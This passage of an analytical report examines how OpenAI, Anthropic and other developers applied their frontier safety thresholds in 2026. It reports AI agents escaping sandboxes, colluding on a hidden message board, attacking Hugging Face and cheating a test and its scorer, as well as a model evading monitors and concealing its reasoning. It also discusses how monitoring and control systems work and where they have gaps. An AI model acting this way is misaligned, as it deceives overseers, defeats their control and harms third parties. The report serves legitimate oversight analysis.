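It is harder to show that the threshold caused the delays.

| What waited | What prompted the delay | When it could resume |
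|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks of strengthening research systems |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical capability | When each workload met the standard |
| The largest reinforcement-learning run | Both | On 28 August, with new requirements in place |
| Wider access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | The Critical designation | As OpenAI expanded access beyond the first testers |
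| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of alignment tests | When it met OpenAI's safety standards |

OpenAI attributed the two-week pause mainly to the Hugging Face incident, so it might have happened without any framework. In September, after another incident, the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from pausing. These pauses show that OpenAI was sometimes willing to delay work for safety, but they also suggest that incidents may have slowed it as much as thresholds did.

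The threshold also failed at first to keep capability from exceeding safeguards. Astra may have had Critical capability before OpenAI's tests on 6 August indicated that it might, so C in the illustration may have exceeded S before anyone noticed.

### The case that OpenAI set its own test

On a less favourable reading, OpenAI wrote the standard after the model reached the threshold and judged itself to have met it. By then it knew roughly what Astra could do and which safeguards it could build quickly. A company in that position can choose requirements it expects to meet soon, perhaps without intending to make them easy. The rule C ≤ S then provides little protection, because the company decides what counts as S after it has seen C.

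OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical on the same day it declared the safeguards sufficient. If the stop clause applied only after a formal declaration, the required halt could have lasted no time. OpenAI had begun acting three weeks earlier, but much of what it did in those weeks depended on its own judgement of what a possibly Critical model required.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported test results without giving the scores it had required. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent was well above the 59 per cent of Sol, an older model, but that comparison can't show whether Astra is safe enough. Its score would meet a threshold of 90 per cent but not one of 99. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for its effectiveness, so OpenAI could have published those thresholds without devising a new method. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*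 had already criticised the framework's sections on safeguards for generally not stating a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI could reply, as Google DeepMind does, that a developer can't always anticipate which safeguards a future model will need. That is a good reason to choose the safeguards later. But OpenAI could still have decided in advance how often attacks must fail, or how quickly it must stop a misbehaving agent, and left its engineers to find the best way to meet those targets.

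When OpenAI released Astra, there was also evidence that the safeguards might not work. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade the internal monitors when OpenAI asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI had told Astra to avoid detection in most of these tests, so they don't show that it would do so on its own. But monitoring was supposed to be the backup if alignment training failed, and it had become less reliable as the model became more capable.

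OpenAI put more weight on evidence that Astra was better aligned. It gave the models difficult tasks like those in the Hugging Face incident, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

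The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in a different test. Mint reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised software supply-chain attacks, which compromise a product that the intended target uses. The institute stressed that its tests attacked no real systems.

Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of unauthorised action without learning to avoid another. But a company that chooses both the tests and the pass marks can reasonably conclude that a model is ready when different tests would give reason for more caution. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

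OpenAI clearly delayed some capability work until it had better safeguards. The thesis is true only if it also waited until those safeguards were good enough, which is much less clear.

### Evidence that would decide between the readings

The most useful evidence would be dated drafts of the August requirements, including the required scores. The first reading would be much stronger if OpenAI had set those scores before testing Astra's safeguards and had held Astra back when it missed one. The second would be much stronger if OpenAI had set or lowered the scores after seeing the results.

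Knowing OpenAI's original schedule would help to measure the delay. If it had always planned to start the large run in late August and release Astra in early September, its new safeguards would have been expensive, but the threshold would have delayed very little. If it had planned both for July, the threshold and the Hugging Face incident together would have delayed them by well over a month.

Outside assessors may be able to judge whether the safeguards work. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

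Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The assessors' reports could identify weaknesses that OpenAI missed. But unless they also examine records from August, the assessors can't establish what OpenAI knew or required when it let work on Astra resume. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI might reveal some of those records.

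The next Critical threshold could provide a better test. OpenAI has released a model with High capability in self-improvement, which is a public warning that fully automated AI research may be getting closer. It could publish the required safeguards and pass marks now, before it knows how the first Critical model will perform. If OpenAI then paused development when that model arrived, until outsiders confirmed that it had met the standard, there would be much less doubt that pairing the threshold with safeguards had limited how fast capability outran safety.

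## What changed when Anthropic reached its AI research threshold?

Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met its research-acceleration threshold, ten weeks after OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework had called for a halt. Anthropic had dropped its stop clause in February, so its determination called for safety projects and reports but not a delay in training. The months before the determination show how hard it is to tell whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, even with access to its private data.

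### Two ways to meet the threshold

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has two tests for automated research, and meeting either is enough. According to Zinner, one is met if Anthropic has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic meets the doubling test when models improve as much in one year as they would in two at a baseline pace. It has to compare the current pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to its research, and the fastest pace it has kept up for an extended period without much help from AI.

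Two further conditions apply. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will produce even greater acceleration. Under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic expects counts as well as one it has observed.

The two baselines can give different answers. Suppose Anthropic's best sustained pace without AI was 10 points a year on some index of capability, but a bigger staff and more computers would by now have raised it to 12. A pace of 20 points would be double the old record but only 1.7 times today's pace without AI. On the natural reading, Anthropic has to double both baselines, so it needs 24. This prevents it from crediting AI with ordinary growth, but it also requires Anthropic to estimate how fast it would be moving today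 without AI, which a graph of past progress can't show.

### Why doubled productivity is not doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold counts faster progress, not more productive staff, and its employees' own estimates show how far apart the two can be.

In October, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figures come partly from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated them as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

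Even if the employees were right, progress might only have doubled. Suppose staff work takes half of a research project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes the other half. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster, the project takes about 54 per cent of its old time, so research goes 1.85 times as fast. Research would go twice as fast if staff work took no time at all, and 1.33 times as fast if AI only doubled the staff's productivity.

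Researchers disagree about how much more productive Anthropic's staff have become. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He notes that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

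In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, considered an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its current AI and having no AI but with technical staff who got through four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

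Kwa estimates that Anthropic would have reached the threshold by the spring of 2026 if it had used productivity as its measure. That would have given it more warning, because researchers become more productive before their work appears in better models. But the threshold would also have depended on a quantity that well-informed people estimate at anywhere from less than 4 to 12.

### What Anthropic reported in August

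Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The blog rud.is observed in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

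Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR, which also saw a private version of the report, found its assessment less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

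The public statement that the figure was below 2 was accurate, because the figure was 1.97. But that is only 1.5 per cent below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Readers who were told only that it was below 2 could not have known that Anthropic might already be at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

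METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, also distinguishes crossing the threshold from posing a high risk. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed what METR called its "early warning threshold" by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

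If the minority was right, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise that it had met its own threshold. At double the old pace, that is nearly eight months' worth of progress. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to act on an estimate of 1.97 as though it had crossed the threshold. Under version 3, the choice between "less than 2" and "roughly 2" affected what the public knew but did not determine whether training could continue.

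Outside review had some influence on what Anthropic published. In May, after reviewing the same section of the February risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to reflect changes its review anticipated.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR also investigated more broadly how fast Anthropic was progressing and why. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

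They interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic also gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, figures for training compute and headcount, and its forecasts for a future model. In a few cases it withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

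METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates how much faster the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 than before.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
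| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies about two years of progress at the past rate in one year. But even with a full year of data from inside the company, the interval extends well below and well above 2. METR could be fairly sure that progress had sped up, but not that it had doubled.

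METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the main estimate may exaggerate the acceleration.

An index of test scores is also an imperfect measure of overall progress in AI capabilities, which is what the policy is about. The tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR limits its overall judgement to "well-specified tasks". AI may be improving more slowly at work where success is harder to define. But METR also found evidence that the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

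The acceleration is much clearer in models that the public cannot use. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and for Haiku 5.5 it had estimated 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

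This is a serious problem for a research-acceleration threshold, because a company may never release the models it uses in its own research. Anthropic, for example, had no plans to release Model 2. Outsiders who track public models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Employees said AI mainly assisted human researchers rather than doing research on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

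An 80 per cent share easily satisfies the condition that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, but it does not mean that AI has doubled the pace of progress. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the increase is 0.9 times that rate. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, it adds 0.72 and everything else adds 0.18. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the earlier rate, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

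With the same 80 per cent share, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier pace for AI to have doubled it. METR's interval extends to 2.8, so its data don't exclude this, but its central estimate is well below that. The calculation assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025. If AI was already contributing more, the pace without it is lower and the ratio is higher.

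The acceleration in late 2025 makes the comparison even harder. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role. Suppose a one-off improvement in training methods raised the pace, and its effect would have faded after six months, but AI then found enough further improvements to maintain the faster pace. The graph would show one steady acceleration, even though it had two causes. How much of it Anthropic should credit to AI depends on how quickly the effect of the original improvement would have faded, which nobody observed.

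It also affects the baseline. If Anthropic had kept up the faster pace of 2025 for long enough without much help from AI, that pace would be the baseline it had to double. The same progress would look like a larger speedup when measured against a slower period, such as March 2024 to October 2025 as a whole. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow.

The remaining condition is about whether continued progress would bring even greater acceleration. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more information.

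People who had seen the evidence, or at least METR's account of it, could therefore reach different conclusions about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of her colleagues' report, thought it already had. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a more cautious statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

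### Three prospectuses in fifteen days

Anthropic announced its own judgment in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public, where American law required it to describe the risks to investors. It filed the first public version on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so companies have reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's prospectus contained more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A general warning is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the problem. Changes between versions are stronger evidence, and Zinner traces several.

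On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise that its development had accelerated significantly until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened, and it kept that admission in the 10 November version. In the terms of the earlier illustration, a company that recognises an acceleration only afterwards has no warning time, so even safeguards that take a week to build will be late.

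According to UA.News's *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, the amendment of 2 November also warned investors that using AI in research could advance Anthropic's models faster than the company could develop, test and put in place suitable safety, alignment and security measures. Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet its threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. It did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build future frontier models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

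On 10 November, Anthropic removed the sentence about current models and disclosed that it had determined it met the threshold. It based that determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in existing ones.

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also thought the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. Zinner observes that this and the later statement can both be true despite the apparent conflict, because the system card is about a single model and the later statement is about where the company's research is heading.

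If-then commitments usually attach safeguards to a particular model, which a company can hold back or delete if it is dangerous. But if the company crosses a threshold because of a trend, there may be no such model, and then a clause that restricts only the deployment of models above the threshold would restrict nothing. To delay capability gains until safety catches up, the company would have to limit the research itself, for instance by postponing training or reducing how much researchers use AI.

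### Is it better to act on an expectation?

Anthropic can act before an acceleration shows up in its models' scores because it counts expected progress. It acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Waiting for those indicators would use up warning time it needs to build safeguards.

How much time Anthropic gained in November is unclear. METR had already estimated the observed pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic was forecasting only slightly more acceleration than might already have happened. If Anthropic had made the same determination in the spring, when the indicators were further from 2, the forecast would have been less certain but much more useful.

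A trigger based on expectations can also be late, if the company's experts underestimate the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both follow the subject closely, but METR later measured a faster pace than either had expected.

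The public can do little to check Anthropic's forecasts. Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's reports, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR submitted an assessment of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic later based its determination.

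Anthropic let METR freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that METR's own team disagreed on.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good argument if the concern is how fast capability advances relative to safety. Publishing ways to speed up capability research could widen the gap between the two across the industry, even if it helped outsiders judge the gap at Anthropic.

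But the argument applies only to publication. Anthropic could show the forecasts in confidence to a government body with the authority to act on them, and rivals would learn nothing. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the material. METR had already seen much of it in confidence but could only report what it found.

### What the determination required

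Under version 3, Anthropic's plans for the threshold address the danger that staff will lose track of what AI is doing inside the company. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might "lose visibility" into some processes, which could then be hard for people to understand and control.

Anthropic's main response is to aim for what it calls "eyes on everything". It would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This could reveal, for example, that a model had secretly altered the training of its successor, but only if the monitoring AI could recognise the alteration and did not share the hidden goals of the model it was checking.

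Anthropic's alignment assessments will combine adversarial testing with attempts to interpret what is happening inside a model. Its other plans for the threshold are the security research and risk reports described earlier.

Some of this work was under way long before November. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. It had also finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. By October it had met its goal of outperforming its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks, which is also part of the plans for this threshold. Starting early was good preparation, but it also means that reaching the threshold added less to Anthropic's obligations than the list of measures suggests.

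Anthropic does not have to finish any of these measures before it continues training. If the "eyes on everything" system took a year to build, Anthropic could spend that year training more capable models at double the old pace without violating its policy, whereas version 2.2 would have required stronger security before training could continue. Anthropic did postpone its next large training run, but its policy did not require it to.

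Mowshowitz had anticipated this when version 3 appeared. In his review, he called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. He thought the parts most likely to matter were the regular risk reports, the roadmap and the requirement that senior figures, including the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, approve major capability advances. They could still slow capability by withholding approval, but that would depend on their judgment at the time, not on whether a given safeguard was ready.

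Anthropic has also given employees more ways to report possible violations of the policy, including an informal route for questions. This protection would have been stronger under the earlier versions, when an employee could have reported that training was continuing without the required security. Violations are harder to report when the policy sets goals and lets the company decide how quickly to pursue them.

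Reporting was Anthropic's main substitute for the pause, so how it reported this determination matters. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed the company's safety publications but not its share offering could easily have missed the news.

On 5 November McCandlish said Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its speed, where it stood under the policy, and new steps on safety and security. In the filing five days later, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied. It was also considering revising the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

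Outsiders could check the determination only if Anthropic published its estimate of the pace without AI, the period it used as its record, and how much acceleration it expected by what date. It could publish these numbers without revealing how it achieved the acceleration. For the determination to limit relative speed, Anthropic would also have to name the safeguards that must be working before it trains its next model.

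## How can safeguards be met on paper while readiness lags?

The rule C ≤ S compares capability with the safeguards a developer counts as in place. But people's safety depends on the developer's actual readiness, T, so the rule protects them only if S is no higher than T. Even a developer acting in good faith can raise S without raising T by requiring less of its safeguards, using them in only part of its work, approving them too readily, or relying on an old approval while its models improve. It can also leave S alone and understate C.

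### Narrowing the standard before it applies

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exemption in its ASL-3 security standard to cover all sophisticated insiders. Shortly afterward, it applied the standard for the first time, to its Claude Opus 4 model.

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. After this change, Anthropic's policy still listed internal employees among the attackers it had to stop, but a footnote limited this to basic insiders. The standard therefore left out the employees who could normally reach the weights.

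Anthropic's policy gives a reason for leaving out two other groups: state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten private groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm these groups could already do. This reasoning is sensible for a state with its own weapons scientists, but it doesn't apply to a disgruntled engineer who could pass the weights to someone who wants a weapons programme.

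The change has a reasonable defence. Trusted insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop, and the chance that one would give the weights to terrorists may be small. Anthropic also published the exemption and promised to keep improving its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. These points may justify accepting the risk, but they don't show that Anthropic had met the original standard.

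The change in wording removed a delay only if Anthropic could not have met the earlier wording when it activated ASL-3. Otherwise, it did not affect how fast capability could advance relative to safety. Neither the policy nor the timing alone shows which is true.

### Narrow and missing triggers

A developer can also avoid the safeguards by defining the threshold so that its models don't reach it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, gives an example. Elon Musk's company xAI set specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored above the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left out those thresholds.

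xAI broke no commitment by changing a draft. It may also have decided that the tests behind the draft's thresholds were poor measures of danger. But anyone who relied on the final version would not have known that a released model had already passed one of those thresholds.

Meta kept its threshold but made it narrow. It promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it listed. If two companies reach the same dangerous capability in the same month, neither model uniquely enables anything, so on a strict reading neither company has to stop. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies had similar exceptions for when rivals are careless, but they required an acknowledgement. Meta would have nothing to acknowledge, because under its wording the threshold would not apply.

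Many thresholds can also be read in several ways. SaferAI scored eight of the twelve companies at 10 per cent or less on how well they state their thresholds in numbers, and it criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that don't specify how much help is meaningful. A company that reads such a phrase generously can honestly believe it is still below the threshold.

### Safeguards that cover only some activities

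The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had powerful safeguards at the time but was not using most of them in that test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI was using it | In the test that led to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Production protections, such as automatic review of risky actions | Products for customers | Off |
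| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents | Off |
| A sandbox, which isolates a model from other systems | Training and testing | On, but it failed |

OpenAI left the production protections off to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need after release. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise told its testers to use models without safety mechanisms that might hide the models' abilities. This is a problem for if-then commitments in general, because developers have to run a model with few restraints, before they know how dangerous it is, to find out whether it has crossed a threshold.

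The same reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only watches a model and alerts staff doesn't make the model look less capable. OpenAI could have run one without spoiling the test.

On 18 August OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A test that was supposed to have no internet access presumably looked safer, though this was true only while the sandbox held. The decision not to monitor the test therefore relied on the sandbox, which monitoring should have backed up.

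OpenAI's framework did not clearly close this gap, because it required misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment, and a test is not a deployment in the ordinary sense. A developer could therefore have every listed safeguard in place for its deployed models and still run a dangerous test without them.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' behaviour. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then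 spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept the results.

The reviewers covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. OpenAI's own timeline runs from the first message between agents on 12 May to the last intrusion into its systems on 19 July. The outside review is therefore good evidence about the attack, but it can't independently establish how OpenAI handled the warnings before the attack.

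Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. Staff repaired the affected service and let the tests resume, but their leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

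### What the replay and the September incident add

OpenAI later tested whether broader monitoring would have helped by running its expanded system on the recorded activity from July, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped them in that time.

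The replay is good evidence that the gap in coverage mattered, because it suggests that OpenAI could have detected the behaviour with a monitor. It is weaker evidence that the new monitor would catch the next incident. In August OpenAI wrote that it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the expanded system includes those improvements, the replay was partly a test on an incident the system had already been adjusted to catch. Replaying one incident also can't show how often the system raises false alarms, and staff who receive too many may respond slowly to a real one.

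The replay also assumes that someone would have acted. In May, people saw part of the problem, but the warning did not reach those who could have stopped it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for who must respond to an alert and who can halt a run or approve restarting it, and these rules may matter as much as the monitor.

An incident in September is a better test because it happened during live training. A model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today also reports. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

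The isolation failed in both cases. Nobody was monitoring the July test, so the agents had days to work. In September, a person was looking at the problem within about 20 minutes. The September case supports OpenAI's decision to expand its monitoring, though one detected incident is not evidence of how many others went undetected.

Some gaps in monitoring may remain. OpenAI's August monitoring rule applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said in October that it monitored every reinforcement-learning run and test for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only "most workloads" for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model between Sol and Astra would be fully covered under the August description but not necessarily under the October one. The two may be compatible, since the August rule concerned only work with tools, but covering only "most"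 workloads could allow another unmonitored test.

A more thorough approach is to block everything that lacks protection, rather than list the activities that need it. OpenAI has moved in this direction with a central system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Each research job needs the system's permission before a model can generate a response, and any job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Once staff or an automated monitor triggers a job's shutdown, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

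Under this arrangement, a forgotten activity should fail to start instead of running without safeguards. But the arrangement doesn't ensure that the safety justifications are good, because OpenAI approves them itself.

### When the developer decides what is enough

A developer that judges its own safeguards can approve weak ones, and outsiders usually have little evidence to challenge the decision. SaferAI's assessment, first published in December 2025, is the most complete account of how far the frameworks allow this.

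SaferAI read the frameworks of twelve AI companies and scored each against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. One or more researchers scored every criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

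The scores for checking safeguards were especially low.

| What SaferAI looked for | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Proof that security measures meet the company's own security threshold | 50% (Amazon) |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse meet their threshold | 25% (six companies) |
| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse | 10% |
| Outside verification of security measures | 25% (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
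| Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | 25% (OpenAI and G42) |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% |

A company can therefore name a threshold and safeguards without showing that the safeguards are strong enough for the threshold. For measures against loss of control, the danger most closely tied to automated AI research, the median score was 6 per cent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

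SaferAI's scores rate written promises, not what companies did, so a company with good private practices and a short framework would score badly. SaferAI also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was well designed. It deliberately chose a demanding standard, so Anthropic's 34 per cent does not mean that the company was a third of the way to being safe. Small differences in score mean little. If the criteria had equal weight, moving three of them from 25 to 50 per cent would raise a company's total by more than the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

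The assessment also predates some important changes. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3, and OpenAI has since invited in outside assessors. But the assessment is evidence that better commitments are possible, because a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

Anthropic's policy shows how much discretion a developer can keep. If the required safeguards were not ready, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker or simpler to put in place. This is sensible because a cruder safeguard can be just as effective. But the same two people decided whether the assurance was the same, and they could be deciding when the alternative was an expensive delay.

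The reviews OpenAI described in November leave similar room. The company itself decides at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient, and its Safety Advisory Group "may" review that judgement.

### When the model outgrows an approved safeguard

A safeguard can be good enough when a developer approves it and become inadequate later without anyone changing it. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. Its models escaped by finding and combining previously unknown flaws. The validation may have been accurate for the models that existed at the time, but it could not guarantee that the sandbox would contain more capable ones.

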